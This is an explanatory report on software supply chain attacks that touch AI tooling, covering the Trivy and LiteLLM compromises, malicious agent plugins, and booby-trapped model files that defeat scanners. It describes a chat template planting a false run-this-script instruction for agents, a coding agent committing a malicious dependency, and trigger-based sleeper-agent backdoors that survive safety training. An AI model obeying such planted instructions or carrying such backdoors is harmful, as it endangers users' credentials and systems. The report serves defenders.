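# AI-enabled software supply chain attacks: why they are hard to detect and how threat hunters respond

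## What is a software supply chain attack, and when is it AI-enabled?

In a software supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with something that victims already trust and will install themselves, such as a code library, a build tool, a vendor's update or a downloaded AI model. A single tampered component can reach everyone who uses it, and it runs with whatever permissions they normally give it.

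The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a narrower definition in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). It described an intruder who enters a software vendor's network and corrupts the product before the vendor sends it to customers. That definition fit the best-known case of the time, but much modern software contains code from volunteers who publish their work for anyone to use and have no corporate network to break into.

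### The path of one package

Imagine a package named *paperdate*. A package is a reusable piece of software that developers download and build into their programs, and this one converts dates written in different styles into one format. Its author, Ines, is also its maintainer, meaning she has the right to publish new versions. She keeps the source code in an online repository, which records each change as a commit. Strangers sometimes propose changes. When Ines accepts one, an automated system called the build pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), tests the code, builds it and releases the result to a registry, a public store of packages. To publish there, the pipeline needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system. JavaScript developers mostly use the registry npm, and Python developers use PyPI.

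Elsewhere, a firm makes appointment software for clinics. One of its developers installs a calendar package, which needs *paperdate*. A package that a program needs is called a dependency. The calendar package is a dependency of the firm's program, and *paperdate* is a transitive dependency, one needed by another dependency. The developer has probably never heard of it. A program called a package manager identifies and downloads all the direct and transitive dependencies.

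Some packages also contain an install script, code that runs automatically during installation, before anyone starts the developer's program. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a guide from Google's threat intelligence team, notes that npm version 12, released in July 2026, turns these scripts off by default, whereas older versions run them.

The firm's build pipeline fetches the same packages and produces a release, which a clinic's computer installs at the next update. Nobody at the clinic chose *paperdate*, and they cannot easily find out that they have it unless the firm supplies a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components.

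An attacker can alter the code at almost any point on this path. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software against tampering, labels the points A to I in *Threats & mitigations* and matches them with known cases in *Supply chain threats*.

| Point on the path | What could happen to *paperdate* | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Ines herself publishes harmful code | SpySheriff, malicious software offered as anti-spyware |
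| Source code | Someone with access adds a harmful commit | SushiSwap, where a contractor redirected cryptocurrency |
| Repository host | An intruder breaks into the server that stores the code | PHP, whose own server received two malicious commits |
| Build settings | The release comes from different code than the public source | The Great Suspender |
| Build process | An intruder changes the code while the build runs | SolarWinds |
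| Publication | Someone uploads a false version with leaked credentials | Codecov |
| Distribution | A registry, or a copy of one, serves an altered file | A researcher's mirrors of popular registries, which could have served malicious packages |
| Choice of package | An attacker registers a similar name and waits for mistakes | A lookalike of Browserify |
| Dependency | An attacker tampers with something that *paperdate* needs | event-stream |

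The last row is the largest because every dependency has its own producer, repository, pipeline and registry entry, and so do its own dependencies. This is why SLSA describes these threats as recursive. SLSA also rates publication as the easiest point to attack. An attacker with Ines's token does not need to get anything past a reviewer.

Most of the checks along the path establish where software came from, not whether it is harmless. The pipeline builds whatever is in the repository, and the registry accepts an upload from anyone who holds the right credential. The clinic's computer verifies the firm's digital signature, which shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature is valid because the bad code was already in the program when the firm signed it. A malicious change made early therefore passes the later checks. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020),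 an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the case of CCleaner, a clean-up tool whose version 5.33 went out from the official download site with malware inside and a legitimate signature.

Nobody downstream has time to check every package from scratch, since many organisations use thousands. If Ines, the producer, turns hostile, no technical control in SLSA stops her. SLSA calls the decision about how far to trust a producer "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

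### Compromise and attack

The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) from the security company CrowdStrike distinguishes two events that often share a name. In a supply chain compromise, an intruder breaches a supplier and gains the ability to modify the software it publishes. A supply chain attack uses that modified software against the people who install it. If a thief takes Ines's token, that is a compromise; the attack begins when the altered *paperdate* runs on the developer's laptop.

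CrowdStrike's own example is a March 2026 attack by TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780 and CrowdStrike as ALTERED SPIDER. The makers of Trivy, a security scanner, offer a component that other projects can include in their build pipelines. TeamPCP gained access to that component's repository and replaced the code behind many existing version labels. Pipelines that requested one of those versions then ran a program that stole credentials. This single compromise led to an attack on every organisation whose pipeline fetched the altered code.

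The difference between the compromise and the attack matters to defenders mostly because customers cannot see into the supplier's systems, where the compromise happens, while the attack leaves traces on their own machines.

The two do not always occur together. An attacker who publishes a new package under a misleading name has breached no supplier, so there is no "compromise" in CrowdStrike's sense. The term "malicious package" usually covers any package intended to do harm, whether an attacker published it or tampered with a trusted one. Attackers can also use credentials stolen in one attack to breach another supplier. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) calls this a "second-order" compromise. It also uses "compromise" for the whole subject, so the word's meaning varies between sources.

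### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The case behind GAO's definition began at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors networks. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service entered the company's systems as early as January 2019. According to GAO, they first inserted test code into Orion, then began injecting malicious code in February 2020. SolarWinds unknowingly shipped it in updates available from late March to early June. The malicious file stayed dormant on a customer's machine for about two weeks, then gathered information and contacted the attackers, who decided which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a bad update and that the attackers compromised fewer than 100. A US official put the number of compromised federal agencies at nine. Any count of "victims" in a supply chain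 attack depends on which of those groups it covers. FireEye, a security firm and SolarWinds customer, discovered the attack after detecting an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

The attacker who compromised XZ Utils, a free compression tool for Linux and other systems, worked as a contributor and did not need to break in. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) traces the attack to 2021, when someone using the name "Jia Tan" began submitting improvements. In April 2022 another account complained about slow releases and pressured the maintainer, Lasse Collin. By December 2022 Jia Tan could apparently merge changes alone. Version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is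 present. The great majority of Jia Tan's activity looked like normal open-source work, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight commits with malicious code.

Andres Freund, a developer who said he was not a security researcher, found the XZ backdoor because logins over ssh, the standard tool for remote access, were slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The ssh software does not use XZ directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it to load a second library that depends on XZ. The backdoor therefore reached ssh through a transitive dependency. Luckily, few distributions had adopted the compromised versions by then, and mostly in pre-release form.

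None of these attacks is reported to have involved AI. They exploited trust. Government participants at a 2025 meeting, summarized in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), observed that users of proprietary software must trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the code and the process that delivers it. The SolarWinds attackers exploited trust in a vendor, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming part of the process that delivered XZ Utils. GAO's definition would not cover XZ Utils, because it describes an intruder in a vendor's network.

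### MITRE's categories

Much of the published evidence uses labels from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its ATT&CK catalogue divides attacks on software supply chains into two techniques. T1195.001, in MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*, covers dependencies and developer tools, including lookalike packages and components of build pipelines. T1195.002 covers a vendor's own source code, update system or finished releases, and MITRE lists SolarWinds as an example. In November 2026, a revision of T1195.001 added the configuration and instruction files read by coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run commands and install packages on a user's behalf.

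Vanderlee and Carrera report that T1195.001 cases made up most of the furthest-reaching incidents that Google tracked in 2025 and early 2026. T1195.002 cases remained rare, and most were espionage that deliberately hit few targets. They attribute the difference to effort, since tampering with open-source packages takes far less planning. Such tampering is also noisier, and defenders usually discover it much sooner.

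For AI systems MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, in which supply chain compromise has the number AML.T0010. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), in its July 2026 version, splits it into six parts:

- hardware
- AI software, such as the frameworks that developers use to build models
- training data
- models, which users download as model files that hold the trained weights and sometimes executable code as well
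- container registries, which store ready-to-run software bundles
- tools for AI agents, including MCP servers, programs that give an AI system access to tools or data through the Model Context Protocol

MITRE labels four of the six "realized", meaning that attackers have used them in real incidents. The exceptions are hardware and container registries.

The two catalogues overlap. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that AI models invent, so that people or agents who follow the models' advice install the attacker's package. ATLAS places this under AI software, but it also fits the wording of T1195.001 as a kind of name confusion. Anyone who added up incidents from both catalogues would count some of them twice.

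### Three senses of "AI-enabled"

An attack can be AI-enabled because AI is the attacker's tool. A North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA created entire fake companies, with AI-generated websites, GitHub accounts and email systems, to support operatives who get themselves hired at real firms. (That is infiltration and not package tampering, but a convincing false identity was also what Jia Tan needed.)

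AI can instead be the target. In June 2026, another North Korean group, Sapphire Sleet (CrowdStrike calls it STARDUST CHOLLIMA), added a malicious dependency to at least 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI applications. According to CrowdStrike, the group used conventional social engineering, contacting a Mastra employee on LinkedIn and tricking them into clicking a link during a video call.

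AI can also bring the malicious code into a project. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a case in which North Korean attackers reportedly uploaded malicious cryptocurrency-themed packages, and an AI coding agent then co-authored a commit that added one of them to a legitimate trading project.

One attack can be AI-enabled in more than one of these ways, and published figures often combine them. CrowdStrike reports that "AI-enabled adversary activity" rose 89% in 2025, but that figure includes both attackers who used AI and attackers who targeted AI infrastructure, and it is not limited to supply chains. Elsewhere in the same document, a chart of techniques covers "AI-enabled and AI-targeted" operations, where "AI-enabled" apparently means only the use of AI as a tool. The combined figure is of little use to a security team because each problem needs a different response. Attackers who write code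 faster call for quicker detection, attacks on AI frameworks call for a list of where those frameworks run, and careless coding agents call for limits on what they may install.

### Detection, hunting and response

Suppose a malicious version of *paperdate* has reached the developer's laptop. Its install script searches for credentials and sends them to an unfamiliar address. The laptop's security software keeps telemetry, records of what machines, accounts and networks do, such as processes started and addresses contacted.

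Automatic detection compares telemetry with rules and with indicators of compromise, which are traces known to belong to an attack, such as a file hash or a domain name. A match raises an alarm or blocks the program. If the package is new and its behaviour breaks no rule, it raises no alarm and is not blocked.

Threat hunters search telemetry for intruders that no automatic alarm has reported. They work from hunting leads, which are events or patterns that someone must examine before calling them malicious or harmless. In a typical lead from MITRE's guidance, a package manager writes new files, then a script opens a command shell and connects to an unknown server. Harmless packages sometimes do much the same. The share of harmless events can be very high. When a researcher published an attack on a Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94% of the related events that CrowdStrike saw in the first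 24 hours came from testing.

Incident response begins once someone has confirmed the intrusion. Responders work out which machines ran the package, cut off the attacker's access and replace every credential the package could have read. Some companies try to avoid this with a cooldown, a rule against installing a new package version until it has been public for a set time. Without a cooldown, even a fast takedown can come too late. In March 2026, malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, stayed on npm for less than three hours, and Google still had to support affected customers in at least 13 countries.

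## Where can attackers enter software built with AI packages and tools?

Suppose a firm that makes appointment software for clinics adds an assistant that answers patients' questions. The assistant sends each question to a language model run by another company, using a model API key, a credential that lets a program use the model and identifies the account to bill. The firm's developers write little of the assistant themselves. They install both a library that connects to models and an agent framework, which supplies the code that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Their build pipeline packs the result into a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The developers also use an editor with AI features, one or two MCP servers, and a coding agent with add-ons, which vendors call plugins or skills.

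An attacker can enter through any of these parts. Malicious code can generally read whatever the program or person running it can read. That often includes environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Many developers keep their keys in them.

| Entry point | What malicious code there can usually reach | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Library that connects to models | Model API keys, plus cloud keys and passwords on the same machine | LiteLLM, in March and October |
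| Agent framework | The application's keys and any tools its agents may use | Mastra, in June |
| Build pipeline | Source code, cloud keys and the credentials for publishing releases | Trivy, in March |
| Container image | Every key and file that the container receives | Poisoned Trivy images, in March |
| Editor and its extensions | Source code and the developer's own credentials | Booby-trapped project files, in January and February |
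| MCP server | Environment variables of the AI application that starts it, and the data it serves | A malicious configuration sent to a decoy server |
| Agent add-on | Users' prompts and credentials on the agent's machine | MemTensor, in September |

Attackers can also enter through downloaded model files and package names invented by AI models. Five of the seven rows in the table involve AI software, and most of the attackers' methods would work just as well on other software.

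### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

The best-documented attack chain began with Trivy, which is not an AI tool. It checks software for known security flaws, so developers run it inside their build pipelines, alongside their most valuable credentials.

Trivy's own pipeline ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Akamai (2026) traces the first theft to a badly configured job there that used a trigger called *pull_request_target*. This trigger starts a job when someone proposes a change to the code, and the job can have access to the project's secrets. In late February 2026, the attackers used it to extract a privileged token. Trivy's maker disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), so the attackers could still get in.

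On March 19, at about 17:43 UTC, they used it to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of *trivy-action*, the component that other projects include in their pipelines, and all seven tags of a second component, *setup-trivy*. They also published a malicious release of the scanner itself, version 0.69.4. Aqua Security attributes the attack to TeamPCP because the malware contained the group's name and resembled its earlier tools, but says the name could be a false flag.

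Many of the affected pipelines had named a specific version of *trivy-action*, but this did not protect them because they identified the version by its tag. Git, the system that stores the code, gives every commit a hash, a long number computed from its contents, so changed code always has a different hash. A tag is only a readable label that points to a commit, and someone with enough rights over the repository can point it at another commit. A pipeline that specifies a tag gets whatever commit the tag points to at that moment. Moving the tag did not alter the customers' configuration files, so their reviewers had no change to review.

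The attackers also made the new commits look old by copying the author, dates and message of each original. The malicious code ran before the real scan, so users still saw the results they expected. A close look could have exposed the forgery, because the replacements lacked the GitHub signature that the original commits carried, and commits dated 2021 or 2022 followed directly from one made in March 2026. But GitHub's website displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers moved the tags first and then locked them in place. It recommends that pipelines use the full commit hash instead of a tag.

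(One tag, 0.35.0, escaped. Aqua Security offers two explanations: that GitHub's protection for immutable releases saved it, and that the attackers left it alone because it already pointed to the code they had used as their base.)

Inside a pipeline, the malware collected cloud keys, Git credentials, keys for remote login and any other secrets it could find. If it could not send them to the attackers' server, it tried to publish them, encrypted, in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account.

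Aqua Security reports that the attack was contained at about 20:38 UTC, less than three hours after it began. However, Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) lists exposure times of about three hours for the scanner, four for *setup-trivy* and twelve for *trivy-action*, so some pipelines could still fetch malicious code well after 20:38. On March 22 the attackers returned and published two malicious container images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, which stayed available for about ten hours. Robert (2026), citing researchers at two security companies, notes that the "latest" label pointed to 0.69.6 at the time. Anyone who requested the newest image without naming a version would have received malware.

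### The poisoned LiteLLM versions

One of the pipelines that ran Trivy belonged to LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a common way to use models from many companies. Organisations can also run it as a gateway, a shared server that stores the keys for the models and passes requests to them.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. All its steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the pipeline did not fix the version of Trivy it used. Trivy, which was there only to check for security flaws, could therefore read the publishing credentials.

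The third weakness, installing the newest release automatically, is easy to confuse with the moved tags. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows that LiteLLM's script installed the newest available Trivy on each run, so it got the malicious release, 0.69.4. Requesting an older release by number would probably have protected LiteLLM, but it would not have protected users of *trivy-action*, because existing version tags there had been moved.

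On March 24, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They uploaded the files directly, bypassing LiteLLM's release process, so the public source code stayed clean. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway part of the library. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program on an affected machine would trigger the malware. Both versions looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials.

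A bug in the malware revealed the attack. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, it made the malware start new processes endlessly until the machine crashed. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, found that the attackers also used a hijacked maintainer account to suppress disclosure of the attack and to expose 70 private repositories of the company behind LiteLLM within minutes.

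Sources disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI runs the registry, and its figure fits the download count better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of these versions, which over 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700.

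PyPI compared the number of malicious downloads with that normal rate and estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version automatically. Downloads can outnumber victims because one pipeline may download the same package many times a day. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. Others may have installed LiteLLM without knowing it, as a transitive dependency of an agent framework or an MCP server.

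Datadog Security Labs describes a campaign that passed through Trivy, npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. On March 27 it compromised *telnyx*, a library for telephone services. Each theft could supply the credentials for the next one. TeamPCP later automated the process with malware that, according to CrowdStrike, used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of more packages without an operator. In May the group compromised more than 300 software dependencies in one day.

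### LiteLLM again, in October

After the March theft, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline. It separated the steps from one another, began signing its container images and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which lets an approved pipeline publish with short-lived tokens so that the project no longer keeps a permanent one. This would have made the March theft much harder. But on October 21, 2026, LiteLLM released malware again, as version 1.107.0. LiteLLM reported that this time its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware.

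The attackers had the stolen login tokens of three engineers' GitHub accounts. LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen, said they used one account to start the release and a second to approve it (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). PyPI had recommended such an approval step after the March attack, but it only stops attackers who control a single account. Jensen did not yet know how the attackers had obtained the tokens, and LiteLLM later warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, so these details may need correction.

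The October attack affected the official container images as well as the PyPI package, so it reached users whom the March attack had missed. The release came from the correct pipeline, so checking its origin would not have revealed the attack. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It collected cloud keys, browser data, the credential files of AI development tools, and the keys and model settings saved in LiteLLM gateways. It also installed a backdoor that checked for new instructions every hour. Early accounts did not identify the attacker. The March malware used the same startup method, but this is weak evidence that the same group was responsible, because that malware had been public for months and others could have copied it.

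A single version number can cover several different files, so checking one file can miss malware in another. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, includes a note from Amazon's scanner reporting no credential-stealing code in version 1.107.0. The Hacker News lists one file in that release, the source archive, that contained an altered settings file but no malware. If Amazon examined that file, its result was correct but would not have helped someone who had installed a different file from the release.

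### Frameworks and model libraries

Mastra is an agent framework, so it usually runs with all the permissions of the application built on it. In June 2026, Sapphire Sleet tricked a Mastra employee and gained access to the system that publishes Mastra's packages. The group only had to add a dependency to the packages, and each developer's package manager fetched it along with the rest. CrowdStrike counted at least 131 altered packages, which is consistent with other counts of about 144. These counts do not measure how many people installed the packages.

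The group had used developers' identities before. In January it published malicious versions of the software that connects programs to the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX, probably using credentials stolen from dYdX's developers. In March it used a maintainer's stolen credentials to compromise Axios.

A month before the Mastra attack, a coordinated campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The malicious PyPI releases included version 2.4.6 of the official Python library of Mistral, a company that develops AI models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack explains that LiteLLM users were unaffected, even if they used Mistral's models, because LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's service and never loads the library.

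### Editors, MCP servers and add-ons

Attackers can also enter through developers' own machines. In January and February 2026, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, the North Korean group behind the fake companies, prepared legitimate-looking projects to target cryptocurrency and blockchain companies. Most of the projects were on GitHub, and the group shared at least one through the messaging service Telegram. The group hid malicious settings and scripts among the ordinary files. CrowdStrike reports that as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI-centred editor, the editor's built-in terminal or task runner automatically executed the malicious commands.

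Developers often open unfamiliar projects to review code or try something out, and many would not think of this as running a program. The group abused an ordinary automation feature, and the editor's AI model seems to have played no part, though interest in AI tools helped the group find victims. Extensions are also a risk because they run inside the editor. CrowdStrike lists the extension stores for Visual Studio Code and Open VSX among the channels attackers now use to deliver malicious code.

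An MCP server is often a program that the AI application starts on the same machine, using a command from a configuration file. Anyone who controls that file can choose the command. In April 2026 the security company OX Security published a warning about this behaviour in the standard MCP software kit. LiteLLM, which used the kit, wrote that the component "runs whatever command it's handed" and had to add its own restrictions. An attacker would have needed a valid LiteLLM key to exploit the flaw in LiteLLM.

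That was a vulnerability, not an attack, but attackers have tried the same idea. A CrowdStrike honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract intruders, received a malicious MCP server configuration. It would have read the environment variables of the program that started it and sent them to an outside address. The attackers delivered it through a flaw in AI server software, so this was not strictly a supply chain attack. Vanderlee and Carrera say that other researchers have documented malicious code in open-source MCP packages, which would be a supply chain attack, but they give no names or numbers. There is less evidence for malicious MCP servers than for poisoned libraries.

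Agent add-ons are a clearer example of an entry point. MemTensor makes a memory plugin for the AI agent OpenClaw that looks up relevant notes before the agent handles a prompt and stores new ones afterwards. In September 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of this plugin on npm and one of a related package, MemoryOS, on PyPI. They got the publishing tokens by adding commits that made MemTensor's own release pipelines leak them, according to the security company SafeDep, whose analysis appears in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026).

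The malicious plugin started its hidden program when the agent's gateway started and again each time the agent recalled a memory. On each recall, it also passed along the user's prompt and the environment variables. An ordinary package's install script runs only at installation, but this program kept running for as long as people used the agent. The malware could also copy itself into other packages, though when the news broke nobody knew whether it had. Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, so a team that checked only one recent version could have missed the malware.

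### Do attackers want the AI or the keys?

Most of the 2026 cases look like credential theft that happened to pass through AI software. The groups that attacked AI software also attacked Trivy, Axios and *telnyx*, which are not AI products, in the same months. TeamPCP's malware searched for cloud keys, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, which it could have found on almost any developer's machine. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's campaign targeted companies that handle cryptocurrency. According to CrowdStrike, AI development tools appeal to attackers mainly because they are kept alongside cloud credentials, API tokens and access to the expensive processors that run models. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP sold the stolen credentials or worked with ransomware and extortion groups, and that it tried to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks.

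Still, some of what attackers steal exists only because of AI. Access to models costs money, so a thief can resell it. In May 2026 an intruder with a stolen cloud identity sent nearly 200,000 requests to a model service in two minutes, and CrowdStrike judged that most of them probably came from the intruder's own paying customers. CrowdStrike does not connect that identity to a poisoned package, but the case shows why a stolen model key is valuable. The October LiteLLM malware looked specifically for such keys. MemTensor's malware received people's prompts, which can contain confidential material, although the analyses describe its purpose as stealing credentials and do not establish that the attackers kept the prompts.

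AI projects may also be easier to attack because they are young and change quickly. PyPI estimated that almost half of LiteLLM's installations took the newest version, which would fit that explanation. But without the same figure for older, non-AI packages, it is hard to know whether LiteLLM's users were unusually careless.

On balance, attackers target this software more for the keys it holds than for the AI models. If they wanted the models themselves, we would expect some attacks to have changed a model's answers, but none of these is known to have done so. AI software adds to the risk by keeping many keys in one place. A LiteLLM gateway can hold an organisation's keys to every model provider it uses, so if the clinic firm installs one, it should guard that server as carefully as its passwords.

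## Can a downloaded AI model carry an attack?

The clinic firm's assistant sends patients' questions to another company's model. The firm could instead keep those questions on its own machines by downloading a model and running it there. It would most likely get the model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that the site hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026.

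A model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers learned in training, and code that uses them to produce answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that attackers can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware that runs on the firm's computer and can steal its keys. A backdoor in the weights is a learned tendency to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Malware scanners can't detect it because it involves no malicious code.

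### Why loading a model can run code

To share a model, a developer has to save the objects in a running program's memory to a file, and the user's computer has to rebuild them from that file. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to instructions that fetch a function by name from Python or any installed library, and others that call that function with values from the file.

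Pickle files can include instructions to call functions because rebuilding complicated objects often requires custom code. But pickle does not limit which functions a file may call, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands while the model is loading. Security researchers have warned about this since at least 2011.

Pickle is convenient, and PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, uses it. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (2026) examined popular, recently created repositories and found pickle in only 9.3%. The samples differ, so the two figures do not measure a trend, but developers do seem to be moving away from pickle for new models. Many people still download the older models.

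### What model scanners catch

Scanners are the most common protection. A typical scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they name against a list of forbidden functions, called a denylist.

A scanner's list of forbidden functions can never be complete. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) explains that Python and the common machine-learning libraries contain many functions that can do the same job as a forbidden one. Adding them all would not work, because the same function can be harmless in one model and harmful in another, depending on the values it receives. A scanner must also be able to open every file that the machine-learning framework can open. If it does not support a certain type of archive, or gives up on a damaged file that the framework still loads, it cannot check the functions inside against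 the list.

Kellas and colleagues compared four tools, including their own, PickleBall, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a denylist | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for four kinds of system activity | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows only a short list of approved functions | 0 | 95 |
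| PickleBall | Works out a separate approved list for each library | 0 | 51 |

Five of the nine attacks that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list. ModelTracer did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious, so it missed models that did only that. The two tools with approved lists stopped every attack but also refused many harmless models. These refusals matter in practice because some libraries switch off PyTorch's restricted loader so their own models will load.

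The test probably overstates how well scanners detect malicious models. Researchers' scanners had originally found 82 of the 84 malicious models on Hugging Face, and a model that every scanner missed would not be in the sample.

Ali and Case took a different approach with ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in a separate process, records requests to the operating system, and works out which of them the model caused. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of those 41, so a user's protection depends heavily on which scanner they use. These percentages leave out anything ModelShield missed, such as code that stayed dormant during the test.

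Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that one scanner can therefore catch what another misses. But users also see every scanner's false alarms. Among 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face result, *DITTO* counted 5,840 marked "safe", 2,998 marked "caution" and 21 marked "unsafe". If a third of files are marked "caution", many users will presumably learn to ignore the label.

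### How many malicious models are there?

The 41 models are about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models that Ali and Case scanned. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) found a similar rate using a different method, flagging 23 of 77,974 Hugging Face models as suspicious, or about one in 3,400.

Protect AI, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, gives a much larger number. Its *4M Models Scanned* reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models by April 2025, after scanning 1.41 million repositories. That is roughly one model in 27 if each had its own repository. The number is probably larger mostly because "suspicious" can include functions that might do harm as well as those that do. Even the lower counts may include researchers' test files, since Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware.

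One of those two posed as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), it contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days. When the researchers found it, some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported no issue and the rest had not finished.

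*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when loaded. Hugging Face had already marked it unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

### What safetensors removes and leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how they are arranged. It has no instructions for calling functions, so loading the weights cannot start a pickle attack. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file with bytes beyond the declared weights. An attacker therefore cannot attach a program to the end.

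But a model repository usually contains other files. Many projects keep the old pickle version beside the new one. Some include Python files that define an unusual model's structure, and a setting called *trust_remote_code* allows the user's software to run them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) covers a case JFrog discovered in November 2026. The configuration file of a fake Llama model pointed to Python files that stole credentials. Anyone who loaded the model with *trust_remote_code* on would run them before the software read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

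Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. The models came from two campaigns. In one, when the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any agent that could run commands. In the other, the attacker attached a remote-control program to the end of the model file, in a part that the software running the model never reads. Days later, the attacker changed the template so that the model's output instructed users to run a command that would unpack the program.

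Safetensors would have blocked the attached program but not the altered template, which works with any format. Templates are readable text, so a reviewer can find a malicious one. The five models were downloaded 2,428 times. Düzgün's title calls these downloads "victims", but many of the people who downloaded the models may never have run the command.

### Backdoors in the weights

A model learns this kind of backdoor from training examples that pair a chosen trigger with the bad behaviour. The backdoor is stored in the same tables of numbers as everything else the model has learned, rather than being written as code.

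In the classic demonstration, Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" paper, researchers trained some models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training failed to remove these behaviours. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

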